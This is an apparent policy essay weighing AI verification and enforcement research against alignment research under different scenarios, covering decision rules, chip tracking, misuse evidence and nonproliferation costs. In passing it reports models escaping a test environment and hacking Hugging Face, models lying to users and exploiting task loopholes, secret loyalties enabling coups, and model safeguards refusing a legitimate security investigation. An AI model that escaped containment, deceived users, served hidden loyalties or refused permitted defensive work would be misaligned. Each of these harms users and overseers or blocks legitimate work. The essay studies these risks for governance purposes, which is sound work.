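Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that researchers can solve alignment in time and a 40% chance that they can't. The funder can pay for alignment research, verification research, or half of each. With some invented values for the good each choice would do, the results are:

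| Funding | Solvable in time | Not solvable in time | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Verification only | 40 | 50 | 44 | 40 | 60 |
| Half of each | 70 | 25 | 52 | 25 | 30 |

No option is best in both scenarios. Doing only alignment research has the highest average value, doing only verification research has the best worst case, and splitting effort between the two has the smallest maximum regret.

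The average depends on the probabilities, which people disagree about. If the funder puts the chance of solving alignment in time below about 45%, the average is higher for verification only than for alignment only. A funder who uses the worst-case rule avoids that disagreement by ignoring probability, and so would choose verification only even if the chance of failing to solve alignment were one in a million.

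A stranger problem with minimising maximum regret is that an option the funder rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone offers the funder a fourth programme, worth 0 if alignment is solvable in time and 100 if it isn't. Its maximum regret is 100, so the funder turns it down. But the offer raises the best possible result in the second scenario from 50 to 100, so the split's maximum regret rises to 75, while that of verification only stays at 60. By this rule, the funder should now switch to verification only.

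The claim about technical governance research doesn't require any of these four. It requires only that the research do some minimum amount of good in every plausible scenario. Verification only and the split both meet a minimum of 25, but no option meets a minimum of 45. Someone has to choose the minimum, and a low enough one would make almost any useful work robust.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, tested how much such choices matter. They simulated a lake that can absorb some pollution but becomes overgrown with algae, perhaps permanently, if pollution passes an unknown threshold. They compared maximising the expected result and following the precautionary principle with three robust approaches: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, accepting anything good enough across many futures, and keeping options open. The three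 robust approaches led to similar strategies. They also found that robust strategies may be preferable to the optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough.

Like the lake, AI has thresholds that nobody can locate and changes that may be irreversible. But there are far fewer good options for managing AI, because most of the tools for limiting it precisely don't work yet. Research on these tools would add options, which is a reason to do it even for someone unsure whether governments should ever restrict AI.

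### Plans that can change

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, planned to meet rising demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It hadn't considered climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry the plan out. RAND counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, which happened in nearly 120 of the 200 cases.

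RAND then kept the same near-term actions but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if it exceeded a set threshold. This cut the failures to about 30. The improvement came entirely from being able to change the plan later. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to put off a decision until more is known.

The water agency could measure the gap it was worried about, and it had corrective actions available, such as storing surplus water or helping customers use less. Governments dealing with AI have neither advantage. RAND also had a working model of the region's water, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development. This matters because an agency can learn about its risk from a count of failures only if the simulated futures fairly represent what could happen. The example supports preparing to change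 course, but it doesn't show how much that preparation would be worth for AI.

### Asking for the means

People can support building the means to restrict AI while disagreeing about whether to restrict it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a restriction. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed the institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

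In "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that AI systems would soon take over the research that produces better AI systems, and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July 2026, the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit.

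The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Even so, the signatories didn't want a pause, according to Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects comments from the letter's supporters, some of whom were closer to wanting a slowdown than others. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that it was obviously good to make sure the option existed. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought people might never need to use it. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". Mowshowitz thinks the letter got broad support partly because it separates preparing for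 a slowdown from carrying one out.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company gives up very little by supporting a request for future tools, so the endorsements are better evidence that the companies take the risk seriously than that they would later accept limits.

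### Recommendations that should be worth it anyway

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published a report on how to act on the request. The institute considered "pacing" too vague and proposed a conditional definition. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute from that research to safety work, protecting society against new AI capabilities, or getting more use out of existing AI. Under this definition, AI might still improve much faster than it does now.

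The report has 23 recommendations for preparing to do this. The Institute for Progress wanted each one to meet five criteria:

1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
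4. It doesn't systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
5. It doesn't set up a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but their case for preparing doesn't depend on that certainty. In his newsletter *Import AI 468* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark likewise values the recommendations because they give governments more options as AI becomes more powerful.

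The third criterion limits regret only if the feared risks never come. For example, two of the recommendations would make it easier to build power supplies and data centres in the US. That would be useful if AI turns out to be safe, but if alignment can't be solved in time, more data centres could bring the danger sooner. The Institute for Progress argues that a larger lead over China would give the US time and bargaining power to manage the risks, but that would help only if the US used the lead for that purpose.

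The six recommendations on verification depend less on how hard alignment is. For instance, companies could use the same technology to prove to one another that they hadn't trained their models on dangerous virology data. That would be useful even if every model did exactly what its users wanted.

### The case for building early

A rough formula shows what the option-value argument assumes. Let *p* be the probability that governments need to restrict AI and recognise this while restrictions could still work. Let *l* be the chance that by then it is too late to start building the tools, *q* the chance that the tools work, and *B* the benefit if they do. The expected gain from building the tools now instead of waiting is about *p* × *l* × *q* × *B*, which has to exceed the cost of building them plus the expected harm from their misuse.

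If *p* is 10%, *l* is 50% and *q* is 30%, the gain is 1.5% of *B*. That would justify a large budget if *B* is the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. The argument relies on the costs being small and on *l* being large because the tools take years to build and the warning may come late.

The tools do seem to take years to develop. Ansari's figures suggest that a treaty couldn't rely on counters inside chips until about 2032. The Institute for Progress reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising technologies don't yet exist as working prototypes. Its plan includes a competition in which teams with small AI clusters sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that someone else cheated. This would still be an easier test than a national intelligence service trying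 to cheat.

But a government doesn't need any of this to restrict its own companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues the US could do so today with essentially no further preparation. For example, it could order companies to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training new models. Auditors could check compliance, and whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. The Institute for Progress also thinks that domestic enforcement may be feasible now, and that rival states could probably enforce an agreement with large-scale inspections or by shutting down data centres.

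So the years of work would make limits cheaper and more precise, especially between countries that don't trust each other. Without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", according to the Institute for Progress. The benefit is still substantial, because governments may wait too long to impose a restriction that would shut down useful services. But it is smaller than the benefit of being able to restrict AI at all, so *B* should be smaller too.

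### How the option can expire

The claim about late warnings has more support. Anthropic pointed out that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI while they wait to find out which scenario they are in.

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, wants governments to be able to restrict AI development sufficiently if they come to believe that continuing it poses unacceptable risks. He lists 15 ways they could lose this ability. He rates four as reversible, such as AI companies gaining political influence, and six as difficult to reverse, such as chips spreading too widely for anyone to track. He thinks the other five would be almost impossible to reverse. They include more efficient training methods and the creation of a model that is catastrophically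 dangerous or could help build one that is.

He puts so much weight on acting early because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor far smaller clusters. Ordering the developer to delete it wouldn't be enough, because the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte, ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

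Barnett also thinks there are no clear signs that a point of no return is approaching. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training a model what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early.

This increases *l* but reduces *p*. If governments can't see the point of no return, they may fail to use a tool that has been ready for years. The water agency could decide in advance how large a gap would trigger a change of plan. Barnett wants governments to track AI capabilities for the same purpose, but admits that existing tests often miss important ones and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Work on verification therefore loses some of its option value unless other people get better at recognising danger.

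Waiting to restrict AI also has to be safe enough. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" had understated the problem. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in a similar way about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. Anyone who shares his view of the danger would want to restrict AI now, not just keep the option to do so.

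### What an unused tool costs

The research is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The Institute for Progress puts a single advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for developing prototypes at perhaps tens of millions. The use of skilled people's time may be a greater sacrifice than the money, since some of them could have worked on alignment.

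Deploying the tools costs more than researching them, even if no government ever restricts training. Barnett makes five recommendations that he says would impose relatively small costs today: track existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, track AI capabilities, and pursue diplomacy. Yet he would have new chips work only if they securely report their location, and he suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would rent chips through the cloud instead. Both measures would noticeably restrict buyers from the start. The claim that an unused tool costs little is therefore more convincing for research and prototypes than for a system installed in every new chip.

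Governments may also be more likely to restrict AI once they have the means, and they may do it badly. Mowshowitz dismisses critics who see "international tyranny" in any groundwork for cooperation, but Barnett gives them some reason to worry. Barnett writes that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, which he counts in its favour because the infrastructure would have many uses. It also means that people who build it for mild, temporary limits can't stop a later government from using it for severe ones.

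However, governments can already restrict AI badly without new tools. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration restricted some models and released others with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. The Institute for Progress fears that public alarm could lead to even cruder measures, such as bans on new data centres, which would block useful AI along with dangerous research. Better tools would at least let a government restrict less, but they would also give more power to an administration that had just shown little regard for rules.

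How much power a governance measure gives the people who run it depends on its design. AI Futures Project prefers, in principle, to have outside experts estimate the risk each company creates and to set a legal maximum. It concedes that a malicious government could abuse this more easily than a limit on how companies divide their compute, because the compute limit would apply to all of them equally. Similarly, a power meter gives inspectors some information about what a data centre is doing, while a licensing system lets whoever issues the licences turn its chips off. Funders worried about abuse can favour tools that only measure, but governments would then be slower to stop a violator.

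## If alignment is easy: misuse, proliferation and the cost of needless limits

The case for verification and enforcement research in the easy scenario starts from the people who would use obedient AI to do harm. It has three premises:

1. Aligned AI still leaves serious dangers, including misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, and the seizure of power by a small group.
2. The tools that people build against misaligned AI also restrain these dangers.
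3. The good the tools do in this way exceeds the harm they do by limiting AI that was safe all along.

Alignment itself gives some protection against misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and if alignment is easy, those refusals may become very reliable. But anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals out of it, and a company or government that wants to misuse its own model can leave them out from the start. So in the easy scenario, the risk of misuse comes mostly from downloadable models, stolen models, and the people who control the best models.

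### How much misuse there is

Criminals and states already use AI for cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attacks by AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers use programs that security teams originally used to test their own defences, in which AI agents search a target for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The attacks have become cheap because the programs are widely available and attackers can combine them with open models or with access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

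The NCSC also said that the agents exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such programs on 8,105 machines. Some of these installations may belong to legitimate testers.

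A rise in serious damage is harder to find. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026). The year before, it handled 204 nationally significant attacks, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. The agency may have counted differently in the two years, and both ended before the rise in September. Still, the totals give no sign that AI had made the worst attacks more common by last summer.

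The newest models' capabilities are more worrying than what attackers have done with them so far. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and told models to gain administrator control of its research systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models ran without their usual safeguards, so the test measured roughly what an attacker could get from a very capable model that simply obeys.

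The attack was easier than a real one in some ways. No human defenders were watching, some of Windows' protections were off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that nobody should take the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

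Biological misuse could do far more harm, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

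Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

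The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. It makes a huge effect from those models unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller but still worrying one, and it didn't test later models or skilled attackers. Hong and colleagues think experts may get more out of AI because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions.

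*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. Together, this study and Hong and colleagues' trial suggest that AI helps beginners much more with working out what to do than with doing it at a laboratory bench. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

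There are arguments that AI could help someone seize power, but no trials have tested them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought point out that anyone who seizes a country has so far needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. They describe three ways AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then use widely, including in the armed forces. Or a small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

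Successful alignment could make this danger worse. A system that reliably obeys its owner will carry out an unlawful order unless someone has trained it to refuse. The same goes for war, since two governments can each use perfectly obedient AI against the other.

Cyberattacks alone show that aligned AI would still leave a security problem, but so far better passwords and timely software updates could mostly contain it. The case for strong limits depends much more on biological misuse and concentrated power, which could do far more harm and whose risks nobody has estimated well.

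### Which tools also restrain misuse

Misusing an existing model may take very little compute. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median attack on AISI's network. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's active parameter count, but if it is 100 billion, processing that many tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as nearly seven million such attacks, so inspectors looking for large training runs would not notice one attack.

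**Chip tracking** is still useful against states and large organisations, because it works the same way whatever the buyer wants the chips for. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee whom prosecutors suspected of illegally exporting servers with restricted chips to China. Chips that securely report their location would make such smuggling harder. They would do little against a criminal group that needs only a handful of chips, or that needs none because it rents access to a model.

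**Customer checks** can reach those smaller users, provided the model stays on its owner's computers. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a user's nationality, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone. The government fully lifted the order 18 days later. Five US senators described these events in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). With better checks, Anthropic could have blocked only the people the order covered.

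Such checks are easier for training than for everyday use. A cloud company can investigate the few customers who rent thousands of chips for months, but users of a finished model send enormous numbers of small requests, often through software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify and control the use of finished models. It found that commercial products already contain the technical basis for 15 of them, but it rated none as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Illegal resellers are a more ordinary problem, because a company can check its direct customers thoroughly and still not know who is using the access they bought.

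**Security for model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, keeps almost all its value if alignment is easy, because the same measures protect aligned and misaligned models from theft. Weight security can't prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Tight security can also make a coup easier by leaving the few people who already control the best model as the only ones able to use it.

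**Proof that nobody has carried out a large training run** keeps less of its value if alignment is easy. It could prevent misuse of a new capability by stopping that capability from appearing, but it would stop the good uses too. It also doesn't address people who take a model that someone else has trained. In an earlier forecast of AI's effect on cyber threats, the NCSC thought it almost certain that most groups outside the leading ones would reuse commercial and open-source models. Training limits also don't restrict capability gained by using a model more intensively. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ operations of training may need only 10²⁴ if the developer lets the model reason for longer or make many attempts at each task.

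Checks on a model's training data, such as proof that a company left out dangerous virology material, are more promising because they reduce the risk of misuse without limiting the model's size.

**Re-running a model's work** to check which model produced it might help against secret loyalties. Suppose independent auditors examine a model before a defence ministry adopts it. The ministry, or a parliament overseeing it, could later re-run samples of the system's work to confirm that nobody had replaced the approved model. The auditors would still have to find any hidden loyalty, which is closer to alignment research than to verification.

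None of these tools can recall weights that a developer has already released. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download. Forlini reports that the Trump administration then considered banning Chinese open models. A ban might keep American businesses from using them, but attackers already breaking the law would still have copies. Ansari notes that users can remove an open model's internal controls by training it further, though controls outside the model, such as those of a cloud provider, can remain in place. The NCSC names cheap open models as one of the main things making attacks cheaper, so these tools cannot prevent some of the misuse already happening.

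The claim that technical governance research keeps its value at every level of difficulty holds better for a varied set of projects than for a typical one. Much of the research's value in the easy scenario comes from customer checks and secure weights, whereas a treaty against dangerous training would depend on being able to prove that nobody is secretly training a model. Chip tracking comes closest to serving both purposes, but a funder can't count on one project to do so. A method for spotting hidden training runs, for example, might be nearly useless if alignment is easy. Work on securing weights would be very useful, but AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for much of it themselves, so a charity's money may add less.

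### Nonproliferation as a way to gain time

Even good controls on the spread of AI won't keep a capability scarce forever, because the cost of reproducing it falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this fall to cheaper computation and better algorithms. The amount of computation that a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

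Multiplying these two rates implies that costs fall by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The few prices available fit this quite well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Two years after OpenAI's GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

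Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of 3.5 each year.

| Years since the first model | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 1 | $286 million |
| 2 | $82 million |
| 3 | $23 million |
| 4 | $6.7 million |
| 5 | $1.9 million |
| 6 | $540,000 |

If the first model cost *C*, a group has a budget of *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, the group can afford to match the model after

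*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *g*

years. A group with $1 million would have to wait about five and a half years.

If export controls and chip tracking doubled the price this group has to pay, they would delay it by less than seven months. Even a tenfold increase would delay it by only 22 months, because each doubling adds the same delay. To keep the capability out of reach permanently, governments would have to make the controls 3.5 times as costly to evade every year. Slowing the fall in costs would achieve more. If the cost only halved each year, perhaps because leading companies kept their best algorithms secret, the group would have to wait ten years. But slower progress in algorithms would also hold back everyone with a legitimate use for them.

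The example counts only compute, and a real group would also need data and skilled staff. But it assumes that the group has to train its own model. If, after a year, someone steals the original or a rival company publishes an equally capable model, the wait falls from five and a half years to one, plus the time needed to get enough chips to run it. The actual delay is the time until the group can first train, steal, distil or download a model with the capability. Judging by Kimi K3, downloading will often come first for general-purpose models. Governments that want a longer delay may therefore achieve more by influencing what companies release than by making chips harder to buy.

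Falling costs also help the leading developers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the "access effect", where smaller developers gain an existing capability, from the "performance effect", where a fixed budget buys better performance. A company that keeps spending $1 billion will have a better model by the time smaller groups catch up with its old one. It could use the better model to prepare defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where attack could be much easier than defence.

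Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the period between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to stop the spread would require more and more intrusive control as costs fell. She would rather use the buffer to make society more resilient. Her account of where controls lead is hard to fault, but controls are still useful for lengthening the buffer, since people can prepare more in two years than in six months.

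The value of a longer buffer depends on what defenders do with it. In late October 2026, governments and companies worked on urgent updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. If defenders find such flaws first, every extra month gives them time to repair more systems. Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on, which is another reason to want a delay.

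But many organisations have tolerated the same weaknesses for years. If they leave them unfixed for another two years, the delay will only have postponed the attacks. Enforcement research complements spending on defence here, and some of its funding might do more good if it went to software updates, vaccines, or screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

### What a needless limit would cost

If alignment is easy, a government that restricts AI for fear of losing control of it gives up benefits and gains only a reduction in misuse. Critics mainly object that restriction delays those benefits, gives less careful states an advantage, concentrates power, and requires surveillance.

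The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an unusually strong case against delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive will eventually die and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. In a simple version of the argument, a person expects to live another *L₀* years without superintelligence, or *L₁* years with it if it doesn't kill them. The probability that it kills them is *p*, so building it increases their life expectancy if (1 − *p*)*L₁* > *L₀*. If *L₀* is 40 and *L₁* is 1,400, this is true for any *p* below about 97%. If alignment is easy, the risk of losing control is close to zero, so building superintelligence greatly increases life expectancy in this example.

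The answer depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure, which holds only if medicine abolishes ageing. Under more cautious assumptions, delay could still cause many deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if a year's delay held back treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, about 600,000 people would die who could have lived. In Bostrom's models, the best strategy is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Even this strategy would need some way to make competing developers pause at the same time.

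Defenders of verification can also point out that research on verification tools doesn't delay medical treatments. A limit on training new models would, but it needn't stop people from using existing ones. How much this reduces the delay depends on whether the treatments people are waiting for will come from wider use of current AI or from models that nobody has trained yet. If they depend on new models, a training limit would delay them nearly as much as a halt would, however accurately inspectors can enforce it.

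Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the open research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that restrictions would move AI development to countries with laxer rules. She also thought a pause would deprive alignment researchers of the newest models to study. She expected chips to keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance in a sudden jump once it ended.

Her concern about other countries applies most to a pause that one country adopts alone. Verification research is meant to make joint limits possible, so it partly answers this concern, but only if the other countries agree to join. Her concern about alignment researchers is much weaker in the easy scenario, where they already have methods that work. A sudden jump would still be harmful, because it would leave people less time to prepare for misuse. Ending the limit gradually, by raising the threshold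 each year, would reduce that problem.

The June order against Anthropic is a small example of how a restriction can help competitors. The five senators wrote in their letter that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order, and that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. All five are Democrats criticising a Republican administration, and a share price is weak evidence of lasting harm. Their account of the attack on Hugging Face is a stronger example. They wrote that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models' safeguards against misuse led to refusals that obstructed the work.

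Concentrated power is harder to address, because controls that prevent one danger of aligned AI can increase another. Keeping a model away from criminals means keeping it in fewer hands, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sole control of the best AI could let those few people seize power. Releasing the weights would avoid that but would also give the model to any criminal who wants it. After Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed a letter in defence of open models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he saw no reason to assume that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, though he too opposed a ban on open models, which he called protectionist and ineffective. Forlini points out that most of those speaking up have a business interest in the outcome.

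There are options in between. Several competing companies could have access to similar capabilities while the public doesn't, and courts, legislatures and opposition parties could use the same AI as the executive. Outside inspectors could check whether a company keeps a much better model for its own use. Davidson and his co-authors recommend this kind of shared access and auditing. Tools for checking which models are running would help, but a licensing system that lets one office turn off everyone else's chips would give a would-be dictator the advantage they warn about. If alignment is easy, that system may well be the worst of the proposals to build.

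Some governance tools also involve more surveillance than others. Tracking large shipments of chips reveals little about individuals, but inspecting what people ask a model could reveal their illnesses, politics and business plans. Ansari notes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. However, monitoring requests is also one of the better ways to catch misuse. Providers can reduce the intrusion by having automated systems look only for a short list of severe harms, deleting other records quickly, and asking for identification only when someone wants the most dangerous capabilities.

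### When better tools do net harm

Since governments can impose needless limits without precise tools, the relevant comparison is between restrictions with better tools and restrictions without them.

Suppose that a crude halt to AI development would reduce its benefits by 100 units and a precise limit would reduce them by 20. Without better tools, governments needlessly impose the halt 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 10 units. With better tools, they use the precise limit instead, and the expected loss stays below 10 units as long as they impose it needlessly in less than 50% of cases. Even if the tools prevented no misuse, they would do net harm only if they made needless restriction more than five times as likely.

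The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that precise limits do much less harm. If the harm from a precise limit were 50 instead of 20, the tools would do net harm once they doubled the chance of a needless restriction. The second is that both kinds of limit last equally long. Voters and businesses quickly notice a halt that takes away services they use, but they might put up with a mild limit for years. A limit that does a fifth as much harm per year but lasts five times as long does the same total harm.

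People who are confident that alignment is easy have good reason to support research and prototypes, because these could make some needless restrictions less burdensome. They also have good reason to oppose permanent controls in every chip, because those would affect buyers even when no limit was in force.

Several choices in the design of a limit can reduce its cost:

- **Aim at a dangerous capability where possible.** A rule against training on certain virology data leaves most medical and scientific AI alone. It works only for dangers that people can identify in advance.
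- **Make the limit expire.** If a legislature has to renew it every year or two, officials have to show that the danger still exists. A rival that expects the limit to lapse may prepare to race ahead when it does.
- **Publish the standard and allow appeals.** The five senators asked the administration to say what evidence justifies a restriction, how a company can challenge it, and what would get it lifted. In an emergency this can take longer than the government thinks it has.
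- **Give defenders early access.** During the June restrictions, the government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 four days before everyone else. A permanent scheme could give hospitals and security teams months to prepare, though someone would have to choose the partners, and every addition to the list would make a leak more likely.

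## If alignment cannot be solved in time: is enforcement the only lever?

Suppose alignment research is going to fail, either because no method exists or because the work would take longer than anyone has. Companies could still build AI far more capable than people, but they couldn't make it safe. The argument that enforced limits would then be the only lever goes like this:

1. Alignment research will not succeed before someone can build the dangerous systems.
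2. The remaining way to avoid disaster is for nobody to build them.
3. Rival companies and states will hold back only if they can check on one another.
4. Checking requires tools that researchers have yet to develop.

Anyone who accepts all four should consider verification research necessary in this scenario, though perhaps not sufficient. Members of MIRI's technical governance team have made the fullest case for stopping, but the treaty they drafted gives some reason to doubt that stopping depends on new tools.

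### Would anything except stopping work?

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta. They argue that developers are not on track to align superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because developers have failed at easier problems. People can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. These failures show that the methods of 2025 were unreliable, but they aren't strong evidence about how long better methods would take to develop. Scher and colleagues don't try to prove their claim, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

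One alternative is to have AI do the alignment research, which Anthropic is working towards. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may already be dangerous. The plan therefore needs AI that is good enough to do the research but weak enough for people to control. Scher and colleagues show that it would be reckless to count on such AI, but not that it is impossible.

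They also doubt that society could defend itself against whatever superintelligence makes possible, since some technologies, such as biological weapons, may be much easier to use than to stop. Winning the race would not help either, because a superintelligence that nobody can align is equally deadly whether an American or a Chinese company builds it. Closer supervision of AI systems might let people use somewhat more capable ones safely, but there would still be a level of capability that nobody should exceed. So the case for not building superintelligence is strong if alignment is going to fail, but nobody knows whether it will, which weakens the case.

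### Do rivals need to check on one another?

A country that pauses AI development alone gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a US pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the US and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

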